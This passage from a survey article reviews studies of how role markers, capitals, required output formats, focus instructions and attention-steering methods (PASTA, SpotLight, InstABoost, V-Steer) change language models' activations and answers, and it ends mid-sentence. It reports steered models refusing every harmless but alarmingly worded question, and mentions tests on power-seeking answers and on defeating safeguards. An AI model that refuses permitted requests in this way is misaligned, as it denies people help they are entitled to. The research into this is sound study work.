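The invented tag beat plain brackets by only two problems, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer XML to any other clear boundary. The system message brought a further gain of nine problems, but part of that came from the tag's name. When the researchers kept the system message and replaced "memory" with a nonsense name, the model rejected the error less often. The wrappers had little effect on final answers, because the model often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake.

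### Which role the model assigns to a token

A role marker labels who wrote a passage, but the style is also evidence of who wrote it. Questions usually come from users, and text that begins "The user wants" usually comes from a model's own chain of thought. Ye and colleagues built a "role probe" to measure how far a model's activations follow the marker and how far they follow the style.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a token's activations as input and estimates some property of the token. If Ye and colleagues had trained theirs on real conversations, it could have learned to recognize style, because marker and style almost always agree there. They instead took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool in turn. Since the words were the same every time, the probe could only learn what the markers did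 to the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the score for chain of thought is

$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability the probe gives to the token being part of the model's own reasoning. The other roles have scores of the same kind.

They first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the tokens of the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. They then removed all the markers, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for the user role.

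The pattern held for user text across 200 real conversations and four models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. When Ye and colleagues put tool markers around user-written text, the text's user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never rose above 20%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. That goes further than their results, because a probe trained on identical words can only work if the markers leave some trace in the activations. They found that a strong style outweighs that trace. This may also explain why the role label mattered so much for the planted arithmetic errors. A bare claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 has almost no style, so there was little to outweigh the label. If this is right, a tag will have the most effect on text without a distinctive style, and the least on text whose style suggests a different role.

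### Capitals and attention weights

Prompt writers often use capitals to make a rule stand out, though capitals don't mark a boundary. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, measured the effect of capitals on attention weights. They used questions from three tests of knowledge, science and reading comprehension, each with a label showing which words contain the answer. They changed only the case of the letters, putting the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case, the answer in alternating case (lIkE tHiS), or everything except the answer in capitals. They averaged the attention weight on the answer over all layers and heads and compared it with the weight in the normal text.

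In Qwen2.5-7B, writing the answer in capitals raised the weight on it by about 2.05 percentage points, whether the rest of the text was in lower case or unchanged. Alternating case raised it by up to 2.77 points, and putting the whole input in capitals raised it by 1.16 points. Title case and the versions that played down the answer mostly changed it by less than 0.4 points.

Accuracy also changed, but not in line with the attention weights. With the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case, Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.85 points. Alternating case drew more attention weight but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. The seven text models without built-in reasoning followed the same pattern, with gains of up to 8.95 points from capitals and a loss of 13.96 points from alternating case in Llama-3.1-8B. A likely reason is that alternating case breaks familiar words into rare fragments, which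 get more attention weight but provide less usable information through their value vectors.

The same splitting could account for some of the extra attention weight. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this because the effect appeared with three kinds of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. But all three probably split alternating-case text into unusual pieces, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

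The accuracy gains are also weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because the capitals always marked the correct answer. Someone writing a prompt would not know the answer in advance, and a model could score higher by choosing whatever looked different. The experiment didn't test the usual case, in which a writer capitalizes an instruction. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because emphatic wording can make these models use a tool too often.

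Two text models with built-in reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b, showed almost no change in attention weights, and their accuracy usually changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought filters out the effect of letter case. This may be partly because a model restates the question in its own words, and in normal case, when it reasons. Reasoning didn't filter out the effect in models that also process images. Across four of these models, unusual case in the text shifted attention weight away from the image by 1.85 points on average, and the two reasoning models showed the largest shifts.

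### The cost of a required output format

Developers also ask models to write tags, or other structured formats, in their answers so that a program can extract the parts it needs. JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields, is the most common choice. A format request should change only how the answer looks. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define its cost as the difference in performance:

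$$\text{Format tax} = \text{Perf}_{\text{freeform}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{format-constrained}}$$

They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one condition they only asked for the format. In another, the software also enforced it by blocking every token that would break the format's grammar, which changes the probability of each possible next token $v$ to

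$$p'_v = \frac{m_v \, p_v}{\sum_w m_w \, p_w}$$

Here $p_v$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $m_v$ is 1 if the grammar allows that token and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The allowed tokens therefore share all the probability. The table gives accuracy in percent without a required format, and the average change in percentage points when Lee and colleagues required one. All models ran with built-in reasoning switched off.

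| Model | No required format | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
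| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models, which have downloadable weights, all lost accuracy. Of the four commercial models, only the oldest, GPT-5-nano, lost accuracy when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5.4-nano's large loss under enforcement comes from XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With JSON it did slightly better than with no format.

In the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy more than enforcing it did, although earlier researchers had mostly attributed the loss to enforcement. Lee and colleagues compared 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss remained when the prompt also included examples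 or a description of the format.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* advises developers to remove format definitions from the prompt where possible and enforce the format with the company's Structured Outputs feature instead. Lee and colleagues didn't test enforcement without mentioning the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text, so their results can't show whether this advice avoids the problem.

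A prompt that asks for a format is usually longer and more detailed than one that doesn't, and this could lower accuracy on its own. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a control for this. One prompt simply told the model to think step by step. Another demanded JSON with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The control asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. These are the percentages of 100 hard mathematics problems solved, averaged over three runs:

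| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed prose prompt is close to a cognitive-style prompt, and the two weaker models scored 8.0 and 8.6 points lower with it than with the plain step-by-step prompt. With JSON, their scores fell another 28 and 19 points. On grade-school problems, where every model scored at least 90% with the plain prompt, JSON changed accuracy by no more than four points.

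Fan argues that writing valid JSON and solving the problem draw on the same limited capacity, so only a model with capacity to spare avoids losing accuracy. On this view, the commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested did well because the problems were too easy for them. As evidence, Fan reports that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON. The difference is seven problems out of 133, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

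The two studies got different results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found that JSON slightly improved its mathematics, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Spare capacity doesn't explain this well, since Haiku's scores without a required format were similar in both studies, at 91.8% and 88.7%. Haiku also scored almost the same as Sonnet on Fan's problems without a required format, but JSON didn't lower Sonnet's score.

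The size of the JSON form is a better explanation. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required many fields, and Haiku often reached the output limit before it finished. Fan attributes much of Haiku's loss to this. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled the limit, so the limit doesn't fully explain the losses. But GPT-4o-mini scored 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON of any shape, compared with 34% in the same test with the full form.

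Both studies found that most of the loss disappears when the model reasons before it formats. When Fan had the models solve the problem in ordinary text and then convert the solution to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. The worst result came when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, a structured request to a program. The model usually wrote only the required fields, without any reasoning, and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text.

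Lee and colleagues got a similar recovery on reasoning tasks, either by switching on built-in reasoning or by using a second call to convert a finished answer. On writing tasks, a judging model rated Qwen3-32B's work 6.8 points lower when it had to write in LaTeX. Stripping out the LaTeX before judging made little difference, so the prose itself was worse. Switching on built-in reasoning didn't help, and the loss was 8.4 points. Writing the piece first and converting it in a second call cut the loss to 0.5 points without built-in reasoning and 2.6 with it. The quality of a writing task depends on how the answer itself is written, and a model that reasons first still has to compose that answer in LaTeX.

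## What being told to focus changes inside the model

Many prompts tell a model what to concentrate on, with phrases such as "think about the reader" or "focus on the deadline". If the model then writes about the deadline, the instruction has changed its text. Its activations will change too, because the word "deadline" is now part of its input. To find out whether the instruction has any other effect, researchers have the model write the same text under different instructions and compare the activations.

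### A concept as a direction in activations

At each layer, a token's activations are like coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, and concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Lindsey (2025) found these directions by subtraction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study. To get the direction for bread, he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with 100 other words, such as "desks" and "justice". This removes what all such requests have in common and leaves what is specific to bread.

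Suppose activations had only three numbers, with (5, 2, 4) for bread and an average of (2, 2, 0) for the other words. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction $\hat{c}$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The strength of the concept in a token with activations $h$ is then the projection

$$p = h \cdot \hat{c} = \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $\hat{c}$. Here are invented activations for one token of a copied sentence under three instructions:

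| Instruction | Activations | Length | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 1) | 3.00 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Think about bread | (3, 2, 6) | 7.00 | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| Do not think about bread | (2, 1, 1) | 2.45 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

The cosine and the projection both show a stronger bread concept when the model is told to think about bread. When the model is told not to think about bread, the cosine is higher than with no instruction, but the projection is the same because the activations are shorter. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a concept remains active when the model is told not to think about it.

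### Copying one sentence while thinking about something else

Lindsey told models to write out a sentence such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories" and nothing else. In the same prompt, he told them to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while writing. He measured the cosine between the activations on the copied sentence and the direction for that word. His baseline was the cosine with directions for other unrelated words.

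In all the Claude models he tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, the concept was above the baseline when he told the model to think about it, and stronger than when he told it not to. In most of them, it was above the baseline even when he told the model not to think about it. So the words "think about" changed the models' internal state, even though the copied text had nothing to do with aquariums. The effect varied a lot between sentences and words, and it spiked on particular tokens.

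Lindsey repeated the measurement at different depths and found that the gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. Older and less capable models typically had a larger gap. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still above the baseline at the final layer, which determines the next token. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by then, so it had almost no effect on the output.

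Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive. Telling Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about the word had much the same effect as telling it to do so, and threatening it with punishment worked like telling it not to. Other versions said that the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organizations.

The effect depends on whether the prompt gives the model a reason to think about the word, not just on whether the sentence containing it is positive or negative. Lindsey tested this with statements that asked nothing of the model, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent.

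*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, reported a similar result in July 2026 using a different method. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which converts activations into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, but words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the list until the last few layers, where the next number replaced them.

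### The size of the effect in open models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying experiment on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and 10 concepts, and compared each instruction with a prompt that had none. For each concept, they measured the effect as

$$d' = \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{instruction}} - \bar{p}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{SD}(p_{\text{none}})}$$

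where $\bar{p}$ is the mean projection over the sentences and SD is the standard deviation between sentences when there is no instruction. If the mean rises from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, $d'$ is 6. A large value means that the change is large compared with ordinary variation between sentences. The concept may still be a small part of the activations.

The table shows results for seven of the models. The first two numeric columns give the rise under "think about" and the fall under "do not think about", each at the layer where it was largest. A negative fall means the concept stayed above the no-instruction level at every layer. For the last column, Kowalski and colleagues asked for thinking at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 "out of 4" and calculated the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the measured strength.

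| Model | Rise when told to think | Fall when told not to | Correlation with requested intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 10.27 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Most models responded strongly to "think about", and size did not predict how strongly. Choosing the best layer makes every figure somewhat too high, so the small values for gpt-oss-120b may mean almost no effect. In most families, the newer models had less control overall, which fits the smaller gap that Lindsey found in newer Claude models. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may be the cause, or that control has moved into forms their measure does not capture. gpt-oss may also be carrying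 out the instruction in its chain of thought, which they would miss because they measured only the copied sentence in the final answer.

The negative instruction left most models close to the no-instruction level, whereas Lindsey usually found some of the concept remaining. Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above the no-instruction level, but the activations were shorter, which brought the projection back down, as in the invented example. The cosine may better reflect what the rest of the model receives, because most current models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. If so, the projection understates how much of the forbidden concept remains.

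The control was also imprecise. Models could strengthen a concept at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence on request, and did this best at the end. They could not start or stop it at an exact word or confine it to a chosen layer. The concept was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the", perhaps because these tokens carry little information, but asking for it only on punctuation did not work. Adding "intensely" strengthened the concept in some models and weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1, so emphatic adverbs do not reliably increase the effect.

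### When the model chooses its own words

A copying task shows that an instruction can work without changing the text, but not how much of its usual effect depends on the text. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the effect with and without changes to the text. They borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live score of their own brain activity and try to change it.

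Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To assign the labels, they projected the model's own activations onto a chosen direction and split the results into high and low. With up to 256 labelled examples in the prompt, they told the model to imitate one of the labels. In the "explicit" version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the "implicit" version, the researchers supplied a random sentence, so the model could change only its activations.

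Control was measured by how far apart the projections were for the two labels, in standard deviations. Models had some control in both versions, but much less in the implicit one, where the early layers showed almost none. Most of the effect therefore came through the words the model wrote. This suggests that telling a model to write down its goal will usually change its internal state more than telling it to keep the goal in mind.

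Control was greatest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, and weaker for most directions without a clear meaning. Control generally increased with model size, unlike in the copying task. This difference may be because the model had to work out the direction from examples, whereas the instruction "think about bread" names it.

Lindsey points out a weakness in the implicit version. The prompt asks for sentences like those with a certain label, so the model may have been preparing to write one when the researchers supplied theirs. The activations would then reflect planned text rather than separate control over an internal state. His own experiment has the same problem, although its prompt clearly tells the model to write only the given sentence.

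### "Do not mention X" and rebound

Psychologists found in the 1980s that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Telling a model "do not mention X" also puts X into its input, which could make the model more likely to mention X.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this with 5,000 prompts and nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. Each prompt gave a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. They defined rebound as

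$$\Delta = \log_2 p(X) - \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\log_2 p(X)$ after the longest 5% of texts. Each unit, or bit, means a doubling of the probability.

The forbidden word was most likely soon after the instruction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rebound averaged 2.83 bits over all lengths when the text after the instruction was about the same topic, with negative values counted as zero. That makes the word about seven times as likely as after the longest texts. When the text repeated what had come before, the average was 0.31 bits. Mann and colleagues report that related text generally produces more rebound than repetition, but in Bloom-560M repetition produced as much. gpt-oss-20b showed almost no rebound.

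They also switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads had been making the forbidden word more likely, and 30% had been making it less likely. Most of the rebound came from 15 to 20 heads.

These results do not show that the word "not" makes a model more likely to mention what it was told to avoid. A word that has just appeared is generally more likely to recur than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, and an instruction to mention the word could have produced the same curve. The comparison prompts left out both the instruction and the word, so they can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. Several of the models had also never been trained to follow instructions.

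In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared three kinds of prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment, and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left the bear out of the prompt. They did this for 17 concepts and trained probes to detect each concept in the model's activations.

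Probes of the model's activations generally scored a concept highest when the prompt asked for it, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and much lower when the prompt didn't mention it. The gap between forbidden and unmentioned concepts depended on which tokens the probe used. In one early layer, the average score over all tokens was 0.79 when the concept was forbidden and 0.16 when it was unmentioned. That average includes the prompt, so the probe may have been detecting the forbidden word there. At the last token, the largest gap was between 0.67 and 0.39, and it shrank in deeper layers.

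The instruction also kept the model from naming the forbidden concept in any of its answers. The concept appeared by name in 10.0% of answers when the prompt did not mention it and 48.3% when the prompt asked for it. Answers written under the instruction were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that did not mention it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. For an ordinary request to leave out a word, then, the main risk is a slight drift towards related subjects.

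### Attention weights and better answers

A concept can become stronger in the activations without attention weights moving towards it, because the value vectors changed or because of calculations within a layer that don't involve attention. Neither Lindsey nor Kowalski and colleagues measured attention weights. Ramnauth and Scassellati did, and found slightly less weight on the concept's tokens when the concept was forbidden in the prompt than when it was requested. A few heads showed the opposite, including one in layer 14 where the weight was 0.068 higher when the concept was forbidden.

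Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, measured the share of attention weight that Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes sound and text, put on its audio input. Adding a focus instruction to the prompt left that share largely unchanged.

They then turned the instruction into a vector by running the model on the same audio with "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and with "Focus on the entire audio", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Adding this vector to the activations at every step of the answer clearly raised the share of attention weight on the audio, mostly in the later layers. So the model's activations encoded the difference between the two instructions, but the instruction had little effect on attention weights when it was only in the prompt.

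Vectors made from more specific instructions also moved attention weights over time. Lin and Lee joined three clips of about five seconds each, such as a cat, a dog and someone speaking French. For each sound they made a vector from a question about where it occurred, contrasted with an instruction to analyse everything. They then looked for the stretch of audio where the vector raised the attention weights most. The table gives the percentage of the correct clip that each method covered:

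| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Asking the model for the start time | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| Reading the change in attention weights | 60.9 | 68.7 |

When asked directly, Audio Flamingo 3 did better than chance mainly because it tended to place every sound at the beginning. The attention weights contained timing information that neither model could reliably include in its answers. But a separate program read that information from the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the models themselves answered any better with the vector.

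Kowalski and colleagues tested whether such instructions affect accuracy. They gave 800 algebra problems at five levels of difficulty to Gemma 3 27B, which scored between 96% and 11% without an extra instruction. Telling it to think about an unrelated concept strengthened that concept inside the model at most levels, although the effect was uncertain on the hardest problems. Accuracy did not measurably change at any level. It also stayed the same when they told the model to "think intensely" without naming a concept. The second result is more relevant to prompts that ask for concentration, because there was no reason to expect an unrelated concept to help with algebra. The study covers one model and one kind of problem, and a concept relevant to the task might have helped.

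### Control without awareness

In these studies, "control" means that an instruction changes activations in the requested direction. Lindsey writes that this may not require awareness of internal states, and suggests a simple mechanism. Some attention heads carry information from earlier words to all later tokens, whatever the text is about. An instruction or incentive could mark a word as important, so that these heads carry more information about it. Models probably learned to do this to write about a requested topic, and "think about aquariums" may trigger the same process when the text is about something else.

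The training history of the OLMo 3 models fits this explanation. Kowalski and colleagues combined their measures of control into a score from 0 to 1. Early in training, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.23. They reached about 0.38 before any training as assistants, and assistant training raised the score only to about 0.4. Learning to predict text seems to have been enough to produce most of the effect.

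When Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared in the Jacobian lens's list of words. This means only that the activations made the word more likely, as one would expect of a model trained on descriptions of people failing at the same task. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Tests of whether models can report their internal states give more direct evidence. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the direction for a concept to the activations of six models that process images and text, then asked each model whether it had an injected thought and what it was. Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and correctly named the concept in 34.7% of trials, compared with 1.3% for Qwen 3.5 4B. Yet in the copying experiment, "think about" had a larger effect on the Qwen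 model (a rise of 10.27) than on Gemma (6.08).

When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues instead asked the Qwen model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, it named the injected concept in 21.3% of trials. A concept can therefore influence what a model writes even when the model does not report it. Injection is artificial, however, and models might be better at reporting a concept that an instruction has strengthened. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the ability to report internal states as highly dependent on context, for reasons that researchers do not yet fully understand.

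## Strengthening an instruction by editing attention

On its own, a prompt instruction to focus on part of the audio hardly changed Qwen2-Audio's attention weights. Attention steering changes attention weights directly while the model runs. A person marks part of the prompt, usually an instruction, and software increases the weight on its tokens. The words stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edit. Attention steering is therefore a good way to test whether attention to an instruction causes a model to follow it.

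### Adding a constant before the softmax

Within an attention head, attention steering adds a constant $B$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax, which multiplies their exponentials by $e^B$. Let $S_I$ be the sum of the exponentials for the instruction and $S_R$ the sum for the rest of the prompt. The instruction's share of the attention weight starts at $p = S_I/(S_I + S_R)$ and becomes

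$$p' = \frac{e^B S_I}{e^B S_I + S_R} = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}$$

where the second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by $S_I + S_R$. For an instruction that starts with a share of 0.10, the formula gives:

| Multiplier $e^B$ | Constant $B$ | Instruction's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The weights must still sum to 1, so any weight the instruction gains comes from other tokens. The edit divides the weight of each token outside the instruction by $p\,e^B + 1 - p$, which is 2.9 in the last row. If a crucial word in the user's question had a weight of 0.03, it now has about 0.01.

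### PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost

The three best-known methods differ in how large a constant they add and where they add it. PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), makes a large change in selected heads. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), works in every head, but only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant everywhere.

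| | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Multiply all weights outside the instruction by 0.01, then rescale them to sum to 1 | If the instruction's share $\psi$ is below the target, add $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to its scores | Add a fixed $B$ to the instruction's scores |
| Multiplier for the instruction | 100 | $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$ | $e^B$ |
| Heads | Selected | All | All |
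| A share of 0.10 becomes | 0.92 | 0.25 (target 0.3) | 0.69 (multiplier 20) |
| A share of 0.001 becomes | 0.09 | 0.23 (target 0.3) | 0.02 (multiplier 20) |

PASTA reduces the attention weights outside the instruction and then rescales all the weights, which has the same effect as adding a constant to the instruction's scores. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each head of a model on its own, using 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B's average score over four tasks rose from 67.3% with a plain prompt to 95.5%, or to 85.9% when the heads were chosen without the tested task. Putting asterisks around the important text instead lowered the average to 49.4%. LLaMA-7B was an early model without instruction training, so current models may well respond better to asterisks. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point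 out in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* that the measure for one of the four tasks, changing "he" and "she" to "they", could reward an empty reply.

Steering every head with PASTA made LLaMA-7B worse at producing JSON than it was without steering. SpotLight and InstABoost steer every head and still improve results, probably because their changes are usually smaller. A multiplier of 100 in every head would leave little weight for the rest of the prompt.

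With a target of 0.1, SpotLight helped all seven models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama 3.1 70B followed every instruction on 54% of the prompts, up from 45%, and Qwen2.5 72B did so on 55%, up from 49%. They first had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, but a user's own prompt may not separate them.

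### Over-focus

In the worked example, a multiplier of 20 reduces the attention weight on everything except the instruction from 0.90 to 0.31. The model may then follow the instruction but miss details of the question, a failure that Guardieiro and colleagues call over-focus.

In a PASTA experiment, the prompt gave GPT-J, another early model, a short biography and asked for the person's occupation in JSON. Steering attention towards this instruction raised the share of replies in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

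A model that focuses too much on an instruction can also apply it where it shouldn't. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told models to refuse questions about them, then asked harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every one. SpotLight changed the results only slightly at its usual target, but higher targets led to many more wrong refusals. Increasing attention to the rule had reduced attention to the words that showed it did not apply.

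Guardieiro and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified model of attention, in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. For two of the three kinds of interference they analyse, a conflicting text must become $p\,e^B + 1 - p$ times as strong to override a boosted instruction, where $p$ is the instruction's share of the rules that apply. The boost also divides the influence of useful text by this factor. A constant boost therefore weakens the question as much as it weakens a conflicting request, because the formula does not distinguish between them.

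They also offer a proof that a high SpotLight target can stop the user's text from contributing. The proof assumes that the instruction's share ends up at or above the target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor proved that SpotLight leaves it at or below the target wherever it intervenes. The last row of the table of methods suggests a better explanation. In a head that gives the instruction almost no weight, InstABoost changes little, but SpotLight raises the instruction's share to nearly a quarter. It does this even in heads that do work unrelated to the instruction, and damaging that work could make the model lose track of the question.

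### The InstABoost tests

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Two of the tasks concern defeating safeguards. The table gives average success rates in percent for the other 13:

| | Expressing an emotion (6 tasks) | Answering as a seeker of power or wealth (4) | Completing text without toxicity (1) | Factual questions (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
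| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| Instruction only | 69.3 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

InstABoost improved results only for instructions about how to answer. When told to sound sad, for example, the model succeeded on 94% of prompts with InstABoost and 60% without it. Increasing attention to an instruction to answer factual questions correctly did not help, presumably because the model still lacked the facts.

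Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never harms performance compared with the instruction alone. On toxicity it scored two points lower, although a gap that small could easily be chance. InstABoost may also have looked safer than PASTA partly because the researchers could tune it to have no effect. They chose its multiplier for each task from a range that started at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, while PASTA had a fixed multiplier of 100 and a fixed set of heads. On both sets of factual questions, InstABoost's scores were identical to those of the plain instruction, as they would be if the tuning had chosen a multiplier near 1.

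Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer's fluency and relevance to the question from 0 to 2 as a measure of side effects. One prompt told the model to answer "How do you define art?" as if it felt sad. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the answer contained many sighs but still described art. With a target of 0.4, it described only the model's supposed sadness, and its relevance fell from 2 to 0. With InstABoost, relevance was still 2 at a multiplier of 19, but fluency was 1, down from 2 at a multiplier of 3. Across all the sadness prompts, average fluency was 1.82 with the instruction alone, 1.48 with InstABoost and 1.04 with SpotLight. For most of the other emotions, fluency with InstABoost was about as high as with the instruction alone, or higher.

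The researchers also tried adding a concept's direction to the activations or removing it. Increasing the strength of these edits tended to make the text repetitive and incoherent, whereas too much attention steering more often produced readable text that did not answer the question.

### Scaling value vectors instead

V-Steer (Zeng et al., July 2026) scales the values and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A token contributes its weight times its value, so multiplying an instruction's values by 3.5 has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.10 to 0.35 in the worked example. The rest of the prompt keeps its weight of 0.90 because the softmax has already run and nothing rescales the total.

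Zeng and colleagues designed V-Steer for conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, where the system instruction should win under the instruction hierarchy. It chooses which heads to change as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and predicts the first token of its answer.
2. For each head $h$, the software calculates how much the system instruction contributed to that prediction, and does the same for the user's conflicting instruction.
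3. It selects the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more by a set margin.
4. In those heads, it multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its answer.

The contribution of a set of tokens $A$ in step 2 is

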